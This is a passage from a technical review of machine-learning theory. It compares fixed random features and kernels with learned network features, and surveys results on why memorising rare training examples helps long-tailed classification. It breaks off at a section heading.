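The target function in Yehudai and Shamir (2019), *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, is a single neuron. It outputs max(0, w* · x + b*), where the input x has d coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The learner has r features f₁, …, f_r, which it must choose without knowing w*, and it predicts with a weighted sum u₁f₁(x) + … + u_r f_r(x). The features can be almost anything, including the units of a deep network with random weights or a kernel's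 similarities to the training examples. Yehudai and Shamir proved that some neuron with a weight vector of length d³ is out of reach. With high probability, an average squared error of 1/50 or less requires

r × max |uᵢ| ≥ exp(c × d) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the input dimension. Gradient descent on a single neuron, by contrast, learns such a target easily.

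To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a learner has to reproduce the linear target w* · x, where x has d dimensions and w* has length 1, by combining r fixed random directions. It can only reach vectors in the r-dimensional space those directions span. Because the directions are chosen without regard to w*, this space captures, on average, a fraction r/d of the squared length of w*. With r = d/2, half of that squared length is missing on average, and Yehudai and Shamir proved that the squared error is then at least 1/4 with overwhelming probability. The problem disappears if the learner can train the direction itself.

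For a linear target, d random features are enough. Nonlinear targets are much harder because there are exponentially many nearly unrelated functions to cover. Yehudai and Shamir construct a wave that rises and falls along one direction w of the input space. For any fixed function, the squared correlation with such a wave, averaged over random choices of w, is exponentially small in d. A modest number of fixed features with modest weights therefore fails to approximate almost all of these waves. Each wave is a sum of 6d² + 1 neurons and a constant. If the fixed features could approximate all of those neurons accurately, they could approximate the wave too, so they must fail on at least one neuron.

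The required accuracy is strict, since w* · x has a standard deviation of d³ and the permitted squared error is only 1/50, but the gap does not depend on this strictness. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites results in which a network with one hidden neuron learns a single-neuron target from about d log d examples, while the corresponding kernel's error stays above a fixed level for any number of examples polynomial in d.

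### Targets that depend on a few directions

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to reconcile these proofs with the good results that kernels often get on images. Their inputs have d coordinates, but the target depends on only d₀ directions, and the learner does not know which. The inputs vary more along those directions than along the rest. Let r² be the ratio of the two variances. The cost to the kernel depends on an effective dimension,

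d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

The theorem covers kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs, including the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth. Such a kernel needs about d_eff^ℓ training examples to learn the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the kernel treats relevant and irrelevant directions alike, so it has to estimate a coefficient for every product of ℓ coordinates. With 1,024 coordinates, there are about 525,000 products of two coordinates, but there would be only 136 if 16 directions mattered and were already known.

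For networks, Ghorbani and colleagues proved a bound on width and not on the number of examples. The units of a trained network can all point along the d₀ relevant directions, so about d₀^(ℓ−1) units are enough to represent a polynomial of degree ℓ, whatever the variance ratio. A linearised network, whose units keep their random directions, needs about d_eff^(ℓ−1). Here are the rough costs of a degree-3 target with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, leaving out constants and logarithms:

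| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for the kernel | Units, linearised network | Units, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 1.05 million | 256 |
| 8 | 128 | 2.1 million | 16,384 | 256 |
| 64 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 | 256 |

The last column shows how many units are enough if their weights are right, but training is not guaranteed to find those weights. In simulations with these dimensions and about a million training examples, trained networks approximated the target better than linearised ones. The trained networks' test error also rose as the variance ratio fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the theory does not explain why.

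The bottom row of the table explains why kernels do well on images. Most of the variation in ordinary photographs is in broad patches of light and dark, which also carry most of the information about the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, where a two-layer network and several kernel methods had similar accuracy on the original images. When they added noise to the fine detail of every image, in both the training and test sets, the kernels' accuracy fell quickly and the network's fell much less. They then replaced the broad patches with random noise, leaving only the fine detail to identify the object. The kernels again lost more accuracy than the networks, on Fashion-MNIST and, in a comparison with convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10.

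None of these separation results is specifically about rare cases. The inputs come from smooth distributions without classes or subpopulations, and the measure of success is average error, which a learner can keep low while getting every rare class wrong. The difficulty comes from the number of directions to search, not from a shortage of any one kind of example. Only the 2022 proof by Laurent and colleagues deals with long-tailed data directly.

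Ghorbani and colleagues found kernels weakest in low-variance directions, which may still be relevant to rare classes. A feature that appears in one image out of 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001 if it is coded as 0 or 1, so features that mark a rare class account for very little of the variation in a dataset. But a network's advantage in low-variance directions depends on finding them during training, and a handful of rare images gives it little to learn from unless common classes use the same directions.

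### Cases where fixed features keep up

Fixed features sometimes match or beat learned ones. Lee and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which infinitely wide networks, which are kernel methods, did as well as ordinary networks or better for many architectures without convolutions. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that even a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 improved at about the same rate as its own tangent kernel up to roughly 10,000 training examples. But on "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's from about 1,000 examples onwards.

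Göring and colleagues define the value of learned features as the error of the tangent kernel minus the error of the network, for the same amount of data. They argue that researchers usually measure how far the features move during training instead. To separate the two quantities, they trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help on new examples, so a good measure of useful feature learning should give clearly different values in the two cases.

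They tried three kinds of measure:

- **Change in the tangent kernel.** For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed in much the same way with correct and shuffled labels. On staircase functions it changed more with correct labels from about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and had little effect on test error.
- **Concentration in the last layer.** This measure counts how few of the last layer's features account for 95% of the network's output. A very low count resembles neural collapse. It did not distinguish correct from shuffled labels on either task.
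- **Directions given to single features.** With 20,000 staircase examples, the last layer of the network trained on shuffled labels had a few strong features and many near zero, as one might expect from successful feature learning. The network trained on correct labels had a more diffuse pattern there. Their test losses were 6.4 and 0.0000002 respectively.

Feature learning can be valuable, and the staircase results are among the clearest evidence of this. But these experiments show that a network with enough capacity to fit random labels can change its features a great deal without learning anything that generalises. Göring and colleagues also note that a network can generalise well with little feature change when its initial kernel already suits the task. In long-tailed classification, feature change can be harmful, as in minority collapse, where training pushes the features of different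 rare classes together.

### One training step in a deep linear network

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) study a setting simple enough to calculate when learned features outperform fixed ones. A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Its output is always a linear function of the input, but its features still change during training. Bhandarkar and Hanin scale a very wide network so that its features can change, train it for one gradient step, and then use the features of layer ℓ for kernel ridge regression. This is kernel regression with a penalty λ that shrinks the predictions to reduce the effect of noise.

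Before the step, the kernel on n training examples is just the table of inner products of the raw inputs, divided by their dimension D. Call this table K₀, and let y again be the list of labels. After a step with learning rate η, the kernel is

K₀ + (η² d_ℓ / n²) × K₀ y yᵀ K₀

where d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6. The new term makes two examples more similar when both resemble examples with high labels, or both resemble examples with low ones. It grows quickly with depth, since d_ℓ is 1 for the first layer and 385 for the tenth. The change matters when η² d_ℓ is comparable to D. With D = 1,000, that takes a learning rate of about 32 in the first layer but only about 1.6 in the tenth.

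Regression with the new kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The penalty shrinks every part of the prediction, including the parts that were right, and the learned features scale the whole prediction back up. When the penalty is small, this scaling reduces systematic error but makes the predictions more sensitive to noise in the training set. With no penalty, the constant is 1 and the learned features don't change the predictions.

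Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin draw inputs that vary equally in all directions except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + γ. The label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ², and ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the direction of that function lines up with the spike. The number of examples divided by the number of dimensions tends to ψ, which is below 1. They proved that learned features beat fixed ones, each with its best penalty, whenever

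(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³)

For ψ = 0.5 and γ = 10, the condition holds when ρ²/σ² is between about 1.3 and 15.7. If σ is 0.5, |ρ| must be above about 0.57. For a weaker spike with γ = 1, the lower limit is 4.5, which is impossible at this noise level because ρ²/σ² cannot exceed 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learned features may also perform better in some cases that don't meet it.

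Fixed features perform better when there is no spike or when the spike is unrelated to the labels. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that in both cases, if the labels contain any noise, the original kernel with penalty λ = σ² outperforms every combination of penalty and feature learning. Learned features can partly offset an excessive penalty, but choosing the right penalty works better.

This seems to contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that networks have the largest advantage when inputs vary equally in all directions, but the two studies used different targets. A kernel on the raw inputs can already learn a linear target, and one step in a linear network can only rescale that kernel's answer. Ghorbani and colleagues used polynomial targets that depend on a few unknown directions, and a nonlinear network can turn its units towards those directions. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite a 2022 study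 by Ba and colleagues in which a single step helped a two-layer nonlinear network even when inputs varied equally in all directions. The 2026 result therefore does not show that networks in general need a spike in their inputs to benefit from feature learning.

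## The case for memorising rare examples, 2019–2026

Image classifiers usually fit every training example, even one that resembles no other. They often reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training images even when accuracy on new images is only 50 to 80%, so they must be fitting outliers and wrong labels too. Standard learning theory treats this as a fault, because fitting an odd example makes the model more complex without any obvious benefit elsewhere. Feldman argued in 2019 that fitting such examples is often necessary when the data is long-tailed.

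### The memorisation score

Feldman's definition of label memorisation compares training with and without one example. For an example i with input x_i and label y_i in a training set S,

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S predicts y_i for x_i] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i predicts y_i for x_i]

The score uses probabilities because training involves randomness, such as in the starting weights. If a network correctly classifies a beetle photograph in 98% of training runs that include it and 8% of runs that leave it out, the score is the difference, 0.9. A typical dog photograph, which the network classifies correctly with or without training on it, scores about 0.

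A high score therefore means that a network cannot learn the example's label from the rest of the training set. The average score over the training set almost exactly equals the gap between training and test accuracy. For a network with 100% accuracy in training and 75% on new images, the average score is about 0.25.

### Why a learner has to fit singletons

Suppose a training set of n examples contains a single photograph of a beetle from below. The photograph may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which has a fair chance of turning up again. It may also be an outlier from a subpopulation a thousand times rarer, in which case fitting it achieves almost nothing. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to fit both kinds to benefit from the first.

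Feldman turns this into a theorem by leaving out any similarity between inputs. There are N distinct points, each standing for a subpopulation. The learner may know a list of possible frequencies, the frequency prior, but not which point has which frequency. Labels are independent of frequencies. Every learner then satisfies

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons it gets wrong

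where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a random point. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared exactly once in n draws. Because the labels carry no information about frequency, each singleton that the learner mislabels costs τ₁ on average. The full theorem adds similar terms for points that appear twice or more.

For a small example, take five kinds that follow Zipf's law and a training set of five examples:

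| Kind | Frequency p | Chance of appearing exactly once, 5p(1 − p)⁴ | Frequency × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.219 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.407 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.388 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.344 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.304 | 0.027 |
| Total | 1 | 1.662 | 0.306 |

A training set has 1.66 singletons on average, and τ₁ is 0.306/1.662, or about 0.18. Mislabelling every singleton therefore adds about 31 percentage points to a learner's error, and mislabelling half of them adds about 15.

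In Feldman's Zipf example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, all of it from kinds that never appeared in training.

The error added by ignoring singletons depends on how much of the data comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If there are no such kinds, a singleton is almost certainly an outlier and ignoring it adds almost no error. Feldman also considers a mixture in which half the data come from n/2 kinds of frequency 1/n and half from n²/2 kinds of frequency 1/n². About 73% of the singletons are then outliers, but the error of a learner that fits only half of its training set is still over 13 percentage points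 higher than that of the best possible learner. If the learner knew the frequencies, it could ignore the outliers with almost no increase in error.

The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. The learner should fit a singleton as long as its given label is more likely to be right than any other. If labelling errors replace 20% of labels at random, ignoring a singleton still adds at least 80% as much error as it would with clean labels. But if a mislabelled example comes from a subpopulation with many correctly labelled examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

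### From one example to its subpopulation

Real photographs hardly ever recur exactly, so fitting one training photograph does little by itself to improve accuracy on new ones. Feldman therefore adds a condition called coupling, which requires that the model's prediction on a training example tend to carry over to the rest of its subpopulation. If λ₁ measures how strongly the prediction carries over from a singleton, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error added by not fitting a singleton becomes λ₁ × τ₁.

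Coupling depends on the feature map. A nearest-neighbour rule has λ₁ = 1 if every member of a subpopulation is closer to the other members than to anything outside it. Large-margin linear classifiers have λ₁ close to 1 when subpopulations are nearly orthogonal in feature space. In Feldman's example, near-orthogonality requires on the order of n² dimensions. One-hot encoding provides no coupling between different words.

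The theorem therefore gives the value of fitting a rare example once the features place it near others of its kind, but does not explain where such features come from. Good features can also make memorisation unnecessary. If features learned from common classes already predict a singleton's label, the network will label it correctly without training on it, and the example's memorisation score will be near 0.

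### Memorising irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved, in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, that an accurate learner may have to store much of the content of its training examples as well as their labels, which are only a few bits each. This content can include details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster. Each cluster fixes the bits at certain positions and leaves the others random. With 1,000 bits and 100 clusters, roughly 100 fixed positions per cluster are enough to match a new string to an earlier one from the same cluster. But a learner with one example of a cluster can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to keep a large share of the 1,000 bits, although about 900 of them are noise.

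The general result covers every learner whose error is within a small constant of the lowest achievable. If X is the training set, M the trained model and P the true distribution, then

I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d

for some constant c > 0. The left-hand side is the information that the model reveals about the training set to someone who already knows the true distribution. Since P contains everything relevant to the task, all of this information is irrelevant. In another task, where the learner predicts the next bit of a noisy string, the model must encode nearly everything in a large group of training examples. Brown and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on synthetic cluster data. Using only the classifiers' outputs, they recovered over 97% of the bits in the singletons on average.

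More data reduces the need for storage, because once every cluster has many examples, the learner can work out the fixed positions and a much smaller model is enough. Features learned from common clusters could also reduce the storage needed for rare ones if the clusters shared their fixed positions, but the proofs assume that clusters are independent. Brown and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification for images and language.

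### Measuring memorisation in image networks

Computing memorisation scores directly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets, giving each network a random 70% of the training images. For every image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not, about 1,400 against 600 on ImageNet.

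The same networks yield an influence score for each pair of a training image i and a test image j:

infl(i, j) = Pr[correct on j with i in the training set] − Pr[correct on j without i]

On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring images include mislabelled and ambiguous ones as well as valid atypical examples. Feldman and Zhang think most randomly chosen images are easy ones whose removal makes no difference.

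Feldman's theory also predicts that memorising individual training images helps a model classify individual test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They searched datasets including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
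|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

About 89% of the strongly influenced ImageNet test images depend on a single training image, as expected if that image were the only training example from their subpopulation. MNIST has few such pairs of training and test images, probably because its images vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

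Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained the network 100 times. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images that the removed images had influenced fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Memorising the removed images therefore helped almost only with the few test images that resembled them.

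Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were visually similar images from different sources. The thresholds also leave out weaker influences, so 2.92% is not an estimate of the total share of ImageNet test images that benefit from memorisation.

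### Memorisation in the features

Feldman and Zhang found little memorisation on CIFAR-100 when they retrained only the last layer of their network. That layer could memorise labels by itself, since it has over 200,000 weights and there are 50,000 training images. They trained one network on all the images, froze its features, and then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time.

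The frozen features came from a network trained on every image, including those left out of a given subset. These features placed the atypical images close to others of their class, so a new last layer could label them correctly without training on them. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorisation happens in the features.

Kang and colleagues found that retraining the last layer greatly improves accuracy on rare classes. Their finding fits this account because their features had also been trained on the rare images. A good result with frozen features may therefore depend on memorisation in earlier training.

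### Theoretical models of useful memorisation

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple case in which one classifier can fit a rare subpopulation and another cannot. Positive examples cluster around a point μ. A share p of the negative examples clusters around −μ, and the rare remainder clusters around 3μ, on the far side of the positive class. In film reviews, the rare cluster might be negative reviews full of positive phrases.

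A linear classifier has a single boundary, so it misclassifies the rare cluster. However far apart the clusters are, its error stays near (1 − p)/2, which is 5% when p is 0.9. A classifier that fits two clusters to the negative class can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero, given enough data and distance between clusters.

Bolatov and colleagues also compared two versions of a pretrained language model on real film reviews. They trained only the last layer of one version and all the layers of the other. The version with frozen features always made more errors. The gap narrowed slightly as they removed the most memorised reviews from the training set, which shortens the tail.

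The linear classifier in the theoretical model lacks a suitable feature as much as memory. If t is the position along the line, measured in multiples of μ, the positive cluster is centred at t = 1 and the negative clusters at −1 and 3. The feature (t − 1)² is 0 at the positive centre and 4 at both negative centres, so a linear classifier using only that feature separates them.

Training can also produce useful features from what looks like noise. Earlier theory of two-layer networks modelled each input as a class signal plus random noise with the same structure in every class, and found that memorising strong noise harms accuracy on new data. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, let the noise vary in different directions in different classes. Noise memorised from one training example can then resemble the noise in a new example of the same class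 and help the network classify that example.

For class k, their bound on the error for atypical examples is a sum over the other classes j of exp(−c × L² × Γ_kj), where c is a constant, L measures how atypical the examples are, and

Γ_kj = (n_k × overlap of class k's noise with itself) / (n_j × overlap of class k's noise with class j's)

Here n_k and n_j are the numbers of training examples. The bound is small when noise is more similar within a class than between classes. In simulations where the ratio was high enough, accuracy was nearly optimal even with almost no class signal.

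Adding examples of another class increases the bound. If one term is 0.01, doubling n_j halves the exponent and raises the term to 0.1. This increase is consistent with experiments by Fang and colleagues, in which larger common classes reduced accuracy on rare ones, although a higher upper bound does not prove that accuracy falls.

Xu and Chen define atypical examples as those whose noise strongly activates the trained network's units for the correct class. This definition favours examples that memorisation can help, so their result explains how memorised detail can generalise within a class, but does not show that it does so for every rare example. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the training images that contributed most to a class's variation reduced accuracy much more than removing those that contributed least.

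### What happens when training limits memorisation

Differential privacy puts a formal limit on memorisation to protect the people whose data are in the training set. Changing one training example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose ε is 1 and a network trained without a certain photograph labels it correctly 10% of the time. Ignoring δ, training on the photograph can raise this to at most about 27%, so the photograph's memorisation score cannot exceed about 0.17.

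Feldman cites 2017 results in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Later work found that private models mainly get outliers and atypical examples wrong, and that accuracy falls more for groups with fewer examples.

The standard private training method limits the length of each example's gradient to a constant C and adds random noise to every update. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed this method in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, using Xu and Chen's data model. They proved a lower bound on how closely a network's weights align with the noise in a training example. The bound grows at each step in proportion to C divided by the combined strength of the class signal and that noise. The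 random noise added to the updates reduces the bound. They also showed that a privately trained network has much higher error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole, and confirmed this in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorisation directly. They assigned each ImageNet training image one of 100,000 labels at random and trained an extra linear layer to predict that label from the network's features. Since the labels are unrelated to the images' content, the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. With ordinary training, it predicted about 70% of the labels correctly.

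Becker and colleagues then added a penalty for features that made these predictions possible. On full ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On random subsets of ImageNet, it helped only when the subset was large. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy, partly because some test images are duplicates of training images. On ImageNet-LT, the network failed to learn any class with fewer than 80 training images, and results for larger classes were mixed.

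The ImageNet-LT result is the most direct evidence that rare classes need memorisation, but the penalty also discourages features that define a small class, not only those that identify single images. A feature that picks out a class of ten images narrows the random label to at most ten possibilities, so the penalty applies to it too. In this experiment, the penalty was also ten times the strength that worked best on full ImageNet.

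Random-label accuracy also measures something different from Feldman's memorisation score. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the two was only 0.08. If two near-identical images are unlike the rest of their class, a model trained without one can still learn its label from the other, so both have low memorisation scores even if the features encode both in detail.

### When memorised exceptions hide a false rule

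*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which memorisation prevents a network from learning a better rule. Suppose 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal. A network first learns to label images by background, which gets the cows on sand and the camels on grass wrong. These errors push it towards recognising the animal, but if it can memorise the exceptions, training error falls to zero and that pressure disappears.

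Bayat and colleagues proved both outcomes for a linear classifier whose inputs contain an animal feature, a stronger background feature and noise unique to each image. The classifier fits the training set perfectly in both cases. As the training set grows, its accuracy on new images approaches 100% if the unique noise vanishes. With enough unique noise, its predictions on new images depend on the background alone, so it is right half the time when cows and camels are equally common on both backgrounds.

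Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses predictions for each training image from a separate network that did not train on it. It adds the logarithms of the predicted probabilities to the scores of the network being trained. If the separate network gives a cow on sand a 10% chance of being a cow and a 90% chance of being a camel, the network being trained must score "cow" about 2.2 higher than "camel" for the two to be equally likely after the addition. Learning features that work on exceptions therefore reduces the loss more than it would in ordinary training.

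The table compares accuracy on four datasets: birds on land or water, faces, sentence pairs and online comments. The worst group is the combination of label and misleading attribute with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average (%) | Ordinary training, worst group (%) | Memorisation-aware, average (%) | Memorisation-aware, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
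| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |

On Waterbirds, memorisation scores under ordinary training were higher for the rare combinations than for the common ones. Memorisation-aware training lowered the scores and made them more even while improving accuracy on the worst group.

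This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, under which memorisation is necessary only when the rest of the training set does not supply the label. The common images of cows contain enough information to label a cow on sand, but the network has learned the wrong feature from them. Coupling is also missing, because a network that memorises one cow on sand by its unique noise still labels the next one a camel. A high memorisation score alone cannot distinguish this from useful memorisation, but influence scores can, because a usefully memorised image also improves predictions on other images of its kind.

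## The 2022 proof that fixed features fail on rare cases

Feldman's theorem gives the value of fitting a rare example when the learner's features already place it near others of its kind. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Laurent and colleagues asked whether anyone could choose such features before seeing the training data. They built an artificial classification task simple enough to analyse exactly. On this task, any feature map chosen in advance gets nearly all the rare cases wrong on average, while a small network that learns its features gets nearly all of them right.

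### A data model made of food words

The small version of the model has 12 words, divided into three concepts of four words each. The vegetables are potato, carrot, leek and lettuce, the dairy words are butter, cheese, cream and yogurt, and the meats include chicken, pork and beef. A sentence is a list of five words. To generate one, the model takes a sequence of five concepts and replaces each concept with one of its four words, chosen with equal probability. Each sequence can therefore produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different sentences.

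The learner sees sentences and their class labels but never the concepts. Each of the three classes has five training sentences. In every class, one sequence of concepts generates four of the sentences and a second sequence generates the fifth. Laurent and colleagues call the first sequence familiar and the second unfamiliar. The familiar sequences represent common subpopulations, and the unfamiliar sequences represent rare ones.

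The test is to classify a new sentence from an unfamiliar sequence. Here is their example, with the one training sentence that comes from the same sequence:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (hidden) | dairy | dairy | vegetable | meat | vegetable |
| Training sentence | cheese | butter | lettuce | chicken | leek |
| Test sentence | butter | yogurt | carrot | beef | lettuce |

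The two sentences have different words at every position. "Butter" and "lettuce" occur in both, but in different places, and the class depends on word order. To see that the sentences belong to the same class, a learner has to know that butter can stand in for cheese, carrot for lettuce, beef for chicken, and so on. The same model can describe images if words represent small patches and sentences represent whole pictures.

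The main results use a larger version, with nine words per sentence, 150 words, five concepts of 30 words each, and 1,000 classes. The concepts can form 5⁹ = 1,953,125 sequences, each of which can generate about 20 trillion sentences, so a test sentence almost never repeats a training sentence. Each class has five familiar training sentences and at least one unfamiliar one. With one unfamiliar sentence per class, the training set has 6,000 sentences and each word appears about 360 times, so the words are common and only certain sequences of concepts are rare.

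Laurent and colleagues use "task" for one complete choice of hidden structure: a partition of the vocabulary into concepts, plus a familiar and an unfamiliar sequence for each class.

### With the right features, one example is enough

Someone who knows the partition can use a feature map that replaces each word with a one-hot encoding of its concept, so that every dairy word becomes (1, 0, 0), every vegetable (0, 1, 0) and every meat (0, 0, 1). The training and test sentences in the table then become the same list of 15 numbers, and their inner product is 5. A sentence from any other concept sequence differs in at least one position, so its inner product with the test sentence is at most 4. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore picks the right training sentence and copies its label.

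Laurent and colleagues proved that for every task there is a feature map with which the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on unfamiliar sentences, provided that no unfamiliar sequence also belongs to a different class. In the larger version, if the sequences are random, the chance that a given unfamiliar sequence matches one of the 1,998 sequences of the other classes is about 0.1%.

This feature map depends only on the partition, so it works equally well for any other task that groups the words in the same way, whatever the sequences are.

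### With features chosen in advance, almost nothing works

For the larger version with one unfamiliar sentence per class, Laurent and colleagues proved that the nearest-neighbour rule gets more than 98.4% of unfamiliar test sentences wrong on average if the feature map is chosen before the task is learned. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes would get 99.9% wrong.

The average is over the random choice of task, training set and test sentence, with every possible task equally likely. The result holds for all feature maps, even those with infinitely many coordinates, so it covers every kernel, including the neural tangent kernel, whose features are set before training. The proof also covers similarity functions that are not inner products, as long as they are symmetric.

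The bound also holds however many familiar sentences the training set contains. More familiar sentences would give a learner more evidence about the concepts, but a fixed feature map has no way to use that evidence. More unfamiliar sentences do help a little. If each unfamiliar sequence has n* training sentences, then

success rate ≤ 0.015 × n* + 1/1000

Each extra example raises the limit on the success rate by one and a half percentage points. A success rate of 50% therefore requires at least 34 examples per unfamiliar sequence, and may require many more, because the actual rate can be well below the limit.

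The result has to be about many tasks, because a perfect feature map exists for any single task. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 150 words to five concepts of 30 words, and a map that suits one assignment is useless for most others. The theorem does not rule out a map that is perfect on up to 1.6% of all tasks.

Laurent and colleagues compare this, very loosely, to a practitioner who designs image features by hand. After years of working with handwritten digits, the practitioner could design excellent features for digits, but would find it harder to design one set that works for both digits and animals. The theorem describes the extreme case of a practitioner who knows only that images consist of patches. Real tasks are fewer and more alike than the tasks in the model, so the 98.4% figure does not apply to hand-designed features in general.

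### The best fixed kernel

The proof begins by finding the best similarity measure available to someone who knows how the model works but not which words go together. For two sentences x and y, with L words per sentence, n_w words and n_c concepts, it is

K*(x, y) = (n_c/n_w)^L × (share of all partitions under which x and y have the same sequence of concepts)

The factor in front makes the values of K*(x, y) for a given x add up to 1 over all sentences y. K*(x, y) is then the probability that y is the training counterpart of x if all partitions are equally likely.

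In the small version, there are 34,650 ways to assign 12 words to three concepts of four. The training and test sentences in the table have the same sequence of concepts only if a partition keeps cheese with butter, butter with yogurt, lettuce with carrot, chicken with beef, and leek with lettuce. These links produce two groups of three words (cheese, butter and yogurt; carrot, lettuce and leek), one pair (chicken and beef) and four unattached words. The groups of three must go into different concepts, each with one unattached word, and the pair goes into the third concept with the other two. There are 6 ways to choose the concepts and 12 ways to place the unattached words, so 72 of the 34,650 partitions qualify.

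The training sentence "butter, chicken, cheese, leek, pork" comes from an unrelated sequence but has the same first word as the test sentence, so that position places no constraint on the partition. The other four positions pair yogurt with chicken, carrot with cheese, beef with leek, and lettuce with pork, which leaves four words unpaired. A partition that keeps each pair within one concept can put two pairs in each of two concepts (18 ways), or two pairs in one concept and one in each of the others (216 ways), for a total of 234 partitions. Because of the single shared word, the best fixed kernel gives this wrong sentence more than three times the similarity of the right one.

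Shared words matter just as much in the larger version. Two different words belong to the same concept in 29/149, or about 19%, of partitions, while a word always belongs to the same concept as itself. Each position with a matching word therefore multiplies the similarity by about 5. Compared with a sentence picked at random, a sentence is this many times as likely to be the counterpart:

| Positions with the same word | Relative likelihood of being the counterpart |
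|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 107 |

The kernel also gives two sentences a somewhat higher similarity when the same pair of words lines up more than once. For instance, if one sentence has "butter" where the other has "cheese" at two positions, both pairings are explained by the single fact that the partition groups those words together. But such repeats are uncommon, so the best fixed kernel does little more than count matching words.

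### The permuted moment

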